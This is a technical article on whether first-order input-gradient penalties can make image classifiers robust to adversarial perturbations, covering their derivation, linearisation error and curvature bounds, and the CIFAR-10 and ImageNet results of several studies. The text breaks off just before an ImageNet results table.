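# Limits of First-Order Gradient Regularisation for Adversarial Robustness: Perturbation Size and Computational Cost

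## What is gradient regularisation, and what are the two objections to it?

Gradient regularisation trains a neural network so that small changes to its input have little effect on its errors. Ordinary gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's output is) with respect to the network's weights. The loss also has a derivative with respect to the input, and this input gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as the pixels of an image change. Gradient regularisation adds a gradient penalty to the training loss, which grows with the norm of the input gradient. Researchers introduced the idea in 1991 to help networks generalise, and since about 2015 they have tried it as a defence against adversarial examples. Critics object that a gradient describes the loss only very close to the input, so the protection should fail for larger changes,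 and that training with a gradient penalty takes too much computation for large networks.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, reports results for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network labels 95.25% of images correctly, but an attack of size 8/255 reduces this to 0.00%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the same attack reduces accuracy from 76.13% to around 0.01%.

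The 8/255 is the perturbation size, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight brightness steps. A perturbation size is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a change. An ℓ∞ attack may change every input coordinate at once, each by at most ε. An ℓ2 attack must keep the Euclidean length of the whole change within ε, but it can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Sizes in different norms are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, and a change of 8/255 in every one of them has a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

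Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. A weak attack can miss adversarial inputs that exist, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. To address this, Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked each of 1,000 test images with several methods and kept the smallest change that succeeded. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network had an error of 4.36% on clean images, 70.82% at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255 and 98.94% at 8/255, so its robust accuracy was about 29% and 1% at those two sizes. Evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled and that needs no tuning. One of the four, Square Attack, does not use gradients, so it is useful for testing defences that work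 by making gradients small.

### From adversarial training to a penalty

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at an input x with its correct label (this ℓ has nothing to do with the one in ℓ∞), w for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over w of the average over the data of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ].

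In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation, within the allowed size, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, start from this min-max problem and note that it is hard to solve because the loss is not convex in either the perturbation or the weights. The usual workaround is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed region, and repeats this K times. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation, and a faster method would be useful.

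The gradient penalty is such a shortcut. To derive it, Lyu and colleagues replace the loss inside the maximum with its first-order Taylor expansion. With g = ∇ₓℓ(x) for the input gradient,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · δ.

The difference between the two sides is the linearisation error, and everything from here on ignores it. Since ℓ(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker only has to maximise g · δ. This is a linear function, so doubling δ doubles the gain, and the attacker uses the whole budget. The maximum is therefore ε times the best value that a perturbation of length one can reach. That best value is, by definition, the dual norm of g:

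‖g‖∗ = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of g · u.

Putting this back gives the loss after the attack, to first order:

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖∗.

Training now minimises the clean loss plus a gradient penalty weighted by the perturbation size, with no inner maximisation.

The norm in the penalty depends on the attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the rule as a lemma: an ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other. The following example, with gradient g = (2, −3, 6) and ε = 0.1, shows where the rule comes from.

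| Attack norm | Worst perturbation δ | First-order rise in loss | Norm of g in the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | ℓ1: 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| ℓ2 | (0.029, −0.043, 0.086) | 0.7 | ℓ2: √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.6 | ℓ∞: largest entry = 6 |

The ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate separately by up to 0.1, so it does best to change every coordinate by the full amount, increasing those with a positive gradient and decreasing those with a negative one. Each coordinate then contributes in proportion to the absolute value of its gradient, and the sum of these absolute values is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. An ℓ2 attacker has a single budget for all three coordinates and does best by moving along the gradient. An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending its entire budget on the steepest coordinate.

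The number of coordinates matters because their contributions add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that in a linear model with enough input dimensions, many tiny changes sum to one large change in the output. With random noise, the contributions mostly cancel. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 gradient had the same magnitude, an ℓ∞ perturbation that followed the gradient's signs would raise the loss by about 55 times (√3072) the typical change from random signs of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues expected vulnerability to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected that to √d, since the usual way of initialising a network gives smaller weights to neurons with more inputs. Their proof covers networks before training, but in their experiments the dependence on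 dimension persisted after training and weakened under stronger regularisation.

For some simple models, the penalty involves no approximation. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) lists linear and logistic regression among the cases where earlier work had shown robustness and regularisation to be exactly equivalent. In two-class logistic regression, the loss depends on the input only through a linear score, so the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the score of the correct class by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, however large ε is. The norm then appears inside the loss function instead of being added to it. A deep network's output is not linear in its input, so for deep networks the formula is only as accurate as the Taylor expansion.

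Many papers square the norm. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version from a softer version of the attacker's problem, in which the attacker may make a change of any length t, but t²/(2c) is subtracted from the gain, where c is a constant. To first order, the net gain is t‖g‖∗ − t²/(2c), which is largest at t = c‖g‖∗, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖∗². In practice, researchers tune the penalty's weight λ as a free parameter, so a given λ does not correspond to a definite perturbation size.

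### The link with single-step adversarial training

For an ℓ∞ attack, the derivation also gives the worst first-order perturbation, which is ε times the sign of the gradient in each coordinate. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Training on the inputs it produces is called single-step adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues thought of this training as a search for hard examples, because it uses the noisy versions of an image that are hardest for the network to classify.

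Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, up to first order in ε, this training and the gradient penalty are the same thing. Their Proposition 3 deals with the version that averages the loss on the clean input and the loss on the attacked one:

½[ℓ(x) + ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ½[ℓ(x) + ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗] = ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗.

The factor is ε/2 because the loss averages two terms and only one contains an attack. Training on attacked inputs alone gives the full weight ε. In the three-coordinate example, if the clean loss is 0.4, the predicted loss after the ℓ∞ attack is 1.5. Their average is 0.95, which equals the clean loss plus the penalty, 0.4 + 0.05 × 11. FGSM training thus matches a penalty on the gradient's ℓ1 norm, and training on single-step ℓ2 attacks matches a penalty on its ℓ2 norm.

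The match extends to the weight updates. Differentiating ε‖g‖₁ with respect to the weights gives ε sign(g) · ∂g/∂w, which contains a mixed second derivative of the loss. Differentiating ℓ(x + δ) with δ fixed gives the derivative of the clean loss plus, to first order, that same term. Single-step training therefore approximates this term by ordinary backpropagation at a shifted input, whereas training with the exact penalty computes it by differentiating twice.

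The methods diverge at larger ε solely because of the linearisation error. Single-step training computes the real loss at x + δ, so a sudden rise there affects the weight update, whereas the exact penalty uses only the slope at x. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, but they read their experiments as strong evidence that the first-order term dominates in practice.

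### From character recognition to adversarial defence

The penalty long predates the problem of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted a network to do better on characters it had not seen in training, and reasoned that small changes in the input should not change the output much. They added to the usual loss a term that depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. A journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), followed. In double backpropagation, one backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second differentiates the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights.

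Lyu and colleagues applied input-gradient penalties to adversarial examples in 2015, but they did not compute the penalty directly. They calculated the worst first-order perturbation and trained on the perturbed inputs, which is approximately equivalent to training with the penalty. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles took a similar approach in 2017. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), they rediscovered the double backpropagation formula, named it DataGrad, and then used a finite-difference approximation instead of computing it.

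Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used double backpropagation as a defence and knew of no earlier analysis of how well it worked. They penalised the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and letters in assorted typefaces (notMNIST). Their networks held up well against transferred attacks, which use adversarial examples made to fool another network, but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under attack. This seriously qualifies the result, because the min-max problem assumes an attacker with full access to the network.

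Later results were mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that simple gradient regularisation helped even against iterative attacks. In *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019) trained networks on MNIST with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of each network output, rather than of the loss. Stronger penalties generally raised accuracy under an FGSM attack of size 0.3, but the best averages for their three networks were 46%, 30% and 6%, and they did not consider any of them robust. Finlay and Oberman called the experimental evidence up to 2019 mixed and wrote that the method had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2019) listed "Double backprop" as a failed defence, along with dropout and weight decay, which gives an idea of the method's reputation but is not evidence of how well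 it works.

### The two objections

Seck and colleagues write that double backpropagation "only provides constraints very near training examples" and so does not solve the problem. They credit this objection about perturbation size to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015). *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* raises it in a list of requirements for a good defence, one of which is that the defence should work for adversarial inputs relatively close to the training data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues argue that double backpropagation fails this requirement because it limits sensitivity only to infinitesimal perturbations.

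The remark by Papernot and colleagues is mathematically correct. A zero gradient at x guarantees nothing about the loss at any fixed distance from x unless something else limits how fast the gradient changes in between. However, they did not test double backpropagation or estimate how near "very near" is. Whether trained networks' gradients change fast enough for this to matter within 2/255 or 8/255 of an image is an empirical question that the remark does not settle.

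The wording also suggests a concern that the penalty acts on training images, while an attacker targets new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking gap between gradient norms on the training and test sets, and suggested that small gradients do not generalise well. This problem would remain even if the first-order approximation were perfect.

The objection about computation appears in the next sentence of the 2015 paper, where Papernot and colleagues call it "very hard or expensive to make derivatives smaller". Lyu and colleagues had made a similar complaint about an earlier penalty on the Jacobian, which they said usually lowered accuracy and slowed training. Finlay and Oberman, who favour gradient regularisation, state the objection most plainly. They describe double backpropagation as the standard technique but add that "it is not currently scaleable to large neural networks".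 They object only to this way of computing the penalty, and they replaced it with a finite-difference penalty, which estimates the gradient norm from the loss at two nearby inputs. A defender of exact double backpropagation could instead reply that hardware has improved so much since these papers that the extra computation is now practical, even for large networks.

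## How far from an input does its gradient predict the loss?

The objection about perturbation size depends on how fast the linearisation error grows as an attacker moves away from the input. Let v be the attacker's change to the input (δ will stand for something else further down). Finlay and Oberman measure the error by the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed the gradient's prediction, over all inputs x and all changes no longer than ε:

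ω(ε) = max over all x and all ‖v‖ ≤ ε of { ℓ(x + v) − [ℓ(x) + v · ∇ℓ(x)] }.

They call ω the modulus of continuity. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a measure that belongs to one input at a time:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x) − v · ∇ℓ(x) |.

ω is one-sided: it counts only changes after which the loss is higher than the gradient predicted, and these are the ones that hurt a defender. γ takes the absolute value, so it is also large at an input where the gradient overstates the danger. On the other hand, ω covers all inputs at once, so one badly behaved image sets its value for every other image.

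Either measure turns the first-order approximation into a real inequality. From the definition of ω,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + ω(ε),

and the same holds with γ(ε, x) in place of ω(ε). The first two terms on the right are the training objective with a gradient penalty, and the last term is what the penalty leaves out. Now let ℓ₀ be a loss below which the network always classifies correctly. An attacker with budget ε cannot cause a mistake at x as long as

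ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + ω(ε) < ℓ₀ − ℓ(x).

Finlay and Oberman conclude that a model is robust if its clean loss is well below the threshold and its gradient and ω are both small. Ordinary training lowers the clean loss, and the penalty shrinks the gradient.

Without a limit on ω, the other two conditions are not enough. Suppose the loss is zero up to a distance of 1/255 from x and then rises with a slope of 1,000. The gradient at x and the penalty are both zero, but at a distance of 4/255 the loss is almost 12. The loss could start rising closer to x, or rise more steeply, without changing the gradient at x.

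Nobody can compute ω or γ exactly for a real network. Qin and colleagues search for the worst change with 50 steps of projected gradient descent. The search can miss the worst case, so their measured γ is a lower bound on the true one. Finlay and Oberman sample the error over batches of images and extrapolate to the extremes with a statistical distribution. They report that the resulting robustness bound fails on some test images, so in practice it is an estimate.

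### From curvature to a distance

For a twice-differentiable loss, curvature limits the error. Suppose the curvature is at most C everywhere. Moving a distance s away from x then changes the gradient by at most Cs, so the slope along the way is at most ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + Cs. Adding up this slope from s = 0 to s = ε gives

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ½Cε².

So ω(ε) is at most ½Cε². The first-order term grows in proportion to ε and the remainder in proportion to its square, and the remainder can equal the first-order term at

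ε = 2‖∇ℓ(x)‖ / C.

How far from an input the gradient predicts the loss depends on the ratio of curvature to gradient. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) call this ratio normalised curvature in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They prefer it to the Hessian's norm because multiplying a function by a constant scales its gradient and Hessian equally without making the function any less linear.

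If gradient regularisation halves the gradient and leaves C unchanged, it also halves the distance, 2‖∇ℓ‖/C, within which the first-order term must be larger than the second-order term. The upper bound on the loss still falls, so the network has not become less robust. But beyond that distance, the penalty may be reducing the smaller of the two terms.

How much protection can a smaller gradient buy, then, if the curvature stays the same? Write Δ for the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x). Setting ε‖∇ℓ‖ + ½Cε² equal to Δ and solving for ε gives the distance within which the class cannot change:

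ε = [ √(‖∇ℓ‖² + 2CΔ) − ‖∇ℓ‖ ] / C.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proves this lower bound for ℓ2 attacks, assuming the loss is quadratic near x. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) proves a version without that assumption, but its C must bound the curvature throughout the ball of perturbations around x. If the loss had no curvature, the distance would be Δ/‖∇ℓ‖, which grows without limit as the gradient shrinks. Curvature limits the guaranteed distance to √(2Δ/C), even when the gradient is zero. Extending the guarantee further requires lower curvature or a larger gap.

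The bound would be pessimistic if the steepest direction and the most curved direction were poorly aligned. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured their alignment on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It was 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, whereas two random directions would score about 0.02. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore also encounters much of the curvature.

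The value of C also depends on the attack norm. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the right measure for ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, Mustafa and colleagues use a matching norm of the Hessian, which can exceed the largest eigenvalue by a factor of up to the number of input coordinates, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10. C can therefore be large for ℓ∞ attacks even when the largest eigenvalue is small.

### Curvature and the penalty weight

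Finlay and Oberman also work out how curvature changes the weight of the squared penalty. Their attacker is again the one who pays a quadratic cost for a change of length t, written here as t²/(2δ), so a larger δ makes long changes cheaper. With g for the gradient and the curvature included, the attacker's net gain is at most

t‖g‖∗ + ½Ct² − t²/(2δ) = t‖g‖∗ − ½(1/δ − C)t².

If δ is below 1/C, the right-hand side rises and then falls as t grows. It peaks at t = δ‖g‖∗/(1 − δC), where it equals

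(λ/2)‖g‖∗², with λ = δ/(1 − δC).

So the squared gradient penalty still accounts for this attacker, but it needs a larger weight than the first-order calculation gives. The weight is 2δ at δ = 0.5/C and 10δ at δ = 0.9/C. Once δ reaches 1/C, the gain from curvature grows at least as fast as the cost, so the expression has no maximum for any nonzero gradient and no finite weight is enough.

Solving the formula for δ gives δ = λ/(1 + λC). At a fixed curvature C, raising the penalty weight λ brings δ closer to 1/C, but δ always stays below it. This limit is on how lightly the attacker can be penalised for long changes, and should not be read as a perturbation size. Finlay and Oberman point out that training does not require knowing δ or C, because λ combines both.

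The paper mistakenly gives the remainder as Cε² instead of ½Cε². The published weight λ is correct for ½Cε². With Cε², the weight would be δ/(1 − 2δC) and the condition would be δ < 1/(2C).

### A linear classifier with a curved loss

The loss of a linear model can still have a large linearisation error. Take a two-class linear classifier and an image it classifies correctly. The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. Suppose the margin is 4, which gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, and the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 200 per unit of perturbation. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−margin). On the clean image, the loss is 0.018 and its slope along the attack is 200 × (1 − 0.982), or about 3.6.

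| Perturbation size | Margin | Gradient's prediction of the loss | True loss | Upper bound with ½Cε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3.22 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| 4/255 | 0.86 | 0.075 | 0.352 | 1.305 |
| 8/255 | −2.27 | 0.131 | 2.372 | 5.052 |

The gradient's prediction is 18% too low at 1/255, which might be tolerable, but it is too low by a factor of 18 at 8/255. The classifier changes its answer when the margin reaches zero, at a perturbation of 4/200 = 0.02, or 5.1/255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the distance to a mistake for a two-class linear classifier is exactly such a normalised margin. The loss when the classifier's answer changes is log 2, about 0.693, but the gradient's prediction does not reach that value until about 48/255, more than nine times as far away.

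The cause is the shape of the cross-entropy, which is nearly flat in the margin while the classifier is confident. As the margin shrinks, the loss bends upwards until each unit of lost margin adds one unit of loss. The curvature along the attack is 200² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is about 707 on the clean image and peaks at 10,000 at the decision boundary, where p is one half. If the 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier all had the same magnitude, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the boundary would be only 3.3, but the curvature along the ℓ∞ attack would still be 10,000.

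The upper bound in the table, which uses C = 10,000, reaches log 2 at 2.9/255. It underestimates the perturbation needed to reach that loss, whereas the gradient alone greatly overestimates it. With the same C and clean loss, reducing the gradient to zero would extend the guarantee only to 3.0/255. The bound is also loose, since the formula 2‖∇ℓ‖/C allows the remainder to match the first-order term from 0.18/255 onwards, but the two actually match at about 1.7/255.

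A classifier's loss gradient can shrink greatly without the classifier becoming more robust. If all the weights and the bias double, the margin becomes 8 and falls by 400 per unit of perturbation. The slope of the loss on the clean image drops from 3.6 to 0.13, about 27 times smaller, so a gradient penalty at that image would strongly favour the new classifier. The decision boundary has not moved, so the class still flips at 5.1/255. At 8/255, the gradient now predicts a loss of 0.005, but the true loss is 4.56. The curvature at the clean image also falls, from 707 to 54, so checking the Hessian there would not reveal the problem.

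### The cross-entropy, the network and the kinks

In a deep network, the cross-entropy is one of several sources of error. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, p the vector of class probabilities, and yᵢ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the input then has two parts:

∇²ℓ = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ,

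where fᵢ is the logit of class i.

The first part is the contribution of the cross-entropy. Qin and colleagues use it to approximate the full Hessian and note that it is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were replaced by its linear approximation. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that the middle matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, has no eigenvalue above ½. Its calculation is about weights but also applies to inputs. The cross-entropy therefore contributes curvature of at most half the squared spectral norm of J (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector). This contribution is close to zero when the network is confident and grows as the attack moves the input towards a decision boundary.

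This part of the error disappears with the loss Finlay and Oberman use in their bounds, which is the largest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This loss is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. For the linear classifier above, it is a straight line, so ω is zero and the gradient predicts the flip at exactly 5.1/255. Values of ω for this loss are therefore not comparable with values of γ for the cross-entropy, even at the same perturbation size, because γ also includes error from the curvature of the cross-entropy itself.

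With the cross-entropy, a small linearisation error γ(ε, x) implies a small first-order rise in the loss. Qin and colleagues prove that |v · ∇ℓ(x)| is at most √(2γ(ε, x)/p), where p is the probability of the correct class, provided that a quadratic approximates the loss well within the ball. Roughly, on a correctly classified image the cross-entropy curves wherever it slopes, so a loss that is close to linear across the ball must be nearly flat. A small gradient does not guarantee a small γ, as the doubled classifier showed.

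The second part of the Hessian is the network's own curvature. Srinivas and colleagues show that, for a chain of one-dimensional functions, the normalised curvature of the whole is at most the sum of each layer's normalised curvature multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. Linear layers have no curvature, but steep ones magnify the curvature of the activation functions that follow them. The weights pᵢ − yᵢ in the formula shrink this part of the Hessian at a confidently classified image, but like the cross-entropy's share, it can grow again as the attacker moves away from that image.

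Networks of ReLUs and linear layers need separate treatment because they are piecewise linear. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Within each linear piece, the logits' second derivatives with respect to the input are zero, so the loss's curvature comes only from the cross-entropy. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) use this in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* to write the loss's input Hessian in closed form.

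Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, add that this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues almost everywhere. The loss is therefore convex within a single piece and lies on or above its tangent, so the gradient never overestimates how much a perturbation raises the loss. This guarantee fails across pieces, because a kink can bend the loss upward or downward.

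The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that this zero is "very local", so it does not show that the network is safe to linearise. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at its edge, and an attack of 8/255 may cross many edges. The remainder ½Cε² does not apply here because its derivation assumed that the gradient changes gradually.

The smooth activation softplus shows why a curvature bound fails for ReLU. Softplus is log(1 + e^(βz))/β for an input z, and it approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative peaks at β/4 in a region whose width shrinks like 1/β, while the total change in slope stays at 1. In the limit, the curvature is infinite at the kink and zero elsewhere, so a curvature bound gives an infinite error or, if the Hessian is sampled only at points away from the kink, no error from the kink.

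ω and γ avoid this trap, because they compare actual losses at a finite distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid it by estimating curvature from the difference between the gradients at two points a fixed distance apart, which registers any jump in slope between them.

### Why the usable radius has to be measured

The formulas give a distance within which the gradient is guaranteed to predict the loss well, but it may also do so beyond that distance. This is because C is the worst-case curvature over the paths an attacker could take. The curvature along the actual path may be much lower, as in the linear example, where it was one ninth of C.

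More importantly, training determines both C and the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning on adversarial examples strongly reduced the curvature of the loss, and a gradient penalty might have a similar side effect. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez unintentionally regularised the Hessian.

Finlay and Oberman argue that their finite-difference penalty straightens the loss by design. It estimates the slope from the loss at a distance h, with an error of at most ω(h)/h, so penalising the estimate also penalises ω(h), which exact double backpropagation does not do. But their h is 0.01 in Euclidean length, and a full ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 174 times as long. Their argument does not establish whether straightening the loss within 0.01 of the input also straightens it that far out.

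Researchers disagree about how much the missing terms matter in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the first-order term dominant, but *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on the linearised loss generally does worse than training on adversarial examples, and attributes this to the strong nonlinearity of the loss. Both findings could be right for the networks and perturbation sizes studied, since C depends on the architecture, the data and the training. The only way to find the usable radius of a given network is to attack it at increasing perturbation sizes and see where its accuracy drops sharply.

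## At what perturbation sizes has the penalty worked in experiments?

Against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 2/255, gradient penalties have protected networks about as well as adversarial training with PGD. At 4/255, the best penalised network on ImageNet has robust accuracy about four points lower than an adversarially trained one. At 8/255, most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the gap is 2.5 points in one study and almost 13 in another. Nearly all of these numbers come from three studies that used different networks, attacks and adversarially trained baselines, so the gaps are not directly comparable across studies.

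### Attacks of about 1/255

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the smallest perturbations. They trained many networks on CIFAR-10, all with six convolutional layers, ReLU activations and a final linear layer. Some were trained with a penalty on the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and others were trained on single-step attacks or seven-step PGD attacks. They varied the strength of each method and attacked all the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

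Strong regularisation of any of these kinds reduces accuracy on clean images, so the useful comparison is at equal clean accuracy, where the penalties did as well as PGD training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change, and the curves for all these methods nearly coincided. A network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, whichever method was used. The choice between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms in the penalty made no difference, since the two were almost proportional across the networks.

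This is good evidence that the linearisation error matters little at 1.3/255. PGD follows the real loss over several steps, so PGD training should have done better if higher-order terms were important at this size. It is weak evidence about larger attacks because, for a smooth loss, going from 1.3/255 to 8/255 multiplies the first-order term by about 6 and the bound on the remainder, ½Cε², by about 39. In the linear classifier of the previous section, the prediction from the gradient was nearly right at 1/255 and far too low at 8/255.

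The experiments also showed that clean accuracy fell rapidly once regularisation passed a certain strength, even though many of the adversarial examples that still worked at that point had perturbations people could not see.

### Attacks of 2/255 and 8/255

Finlay and Oberman tested larger attacks on a larger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNeXt-34 with ReLU activations. They used the finite-difference version of the penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm, at strengths λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. For comparison, they trained two networks on seven-step PGD attacks, one at 2/255 and the other at 8/255. The table gives error percentages, so robust accuracy is 100 minus each number.

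| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 6.17 | 16.80 | 53.90 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 |

Papernot and colleagues objected that penalising derivatives constrains a network only very near its training examples. In this experiment, the stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 1% to about 41%, so its effect extends to perturbations of that size, even though the finite-difference step is only 0.01.

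How the penalty compares with adversarial training depends on the baseline. The network trained on attacks of 8/255 makes 4.4 points more errors than the penalised network at 2/255 and 12.7 points fewer at 8/255. It also makes many more errors on clean images. The network trained on attacks of 2/255 makes fewer errors than the network with the stronger penalty, by 2.9 points on clean images, 1.7 points at 2/255 and 4.8 points at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better "by about 5% percent" at both sizes, but this understates the gap at 8/255, where the better of their two baselines leads by 12.7 points.

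A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced error at 8/255 by 11.7 points and increased error on clean images by 2.6 points, but Finlay and Oberman report no results for λ above 1.

Their ImageNet results are worse and harder to interpret. They trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm and measured top-5 error, a lenient measure that counts a mistake only when the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. With λ = 1, the penalty raised the error on clean images from 6.94% to 10.26%. It lowered the error from 90.21% to 52.79% at 2/255, but only from 98.94% to 95.93% at 8/255. The ℓ2 norm matches ℓ2 attacks, whereas this test used ℓ∞ attacks. There was also no adversarially trained network to compare with, because training one took too long. The results therefore do not show whether another defence would have done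 better on the same network.

The penalty seems to have worked better than adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The smallest successful change had an average Euclidean length of 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.74 for the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and 0.81 for a network with an ℓ2 penalty at λ = 1. The comparison gives the penalty an advantage because the adversarially trained network had trained against a different kind of attack. The penalised network also misclassified 20.31% of clean images, four percentage points more than the adversarially trained network.

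Both studies predate AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020, so their robust accuracies may be too high. Such errors can be large. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with AutoAttack, lists three defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman's numbers are probably more accurate than most from that period, because one of their four attacks did not use gradients.

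### ImageNet at 4/255

The strongest case for the penalty at a larger size comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used Swin-B, the base-size version of the Swin Transformer, an image classifier with attention layers and smooth activations in place of ReLUs. Smoothness was decisive when they compared activations on another network. They started from publicly available weights that already classified ImageNet well, and trained with the penalty for another 100 passes through the data. Their baseline started from the same kind of weights and trained for equally long on three-step PGD attacks of size 4/255. The rest of the training recipe was the same, apart from small changes to the learning rate and batch size.

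Their training loss uses exact double backpropagation and the plain ℓ1 norm, not its square:

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225.

ImageNet software usually divides pixel values by their standard deviation σ before passing them to the network. Dividing ε by σ converts the perturbation size to the same scale, so in ordinary pixel units the second term is 1.2 × 4/255 times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The norm's weight relative to the clean loss is 1.5 × 4/255, or 6/255. To first order, the network is therefore trained against an attack of size 6/255, which is 50% larger than the attack used to train the baseline.

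Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, in percent:

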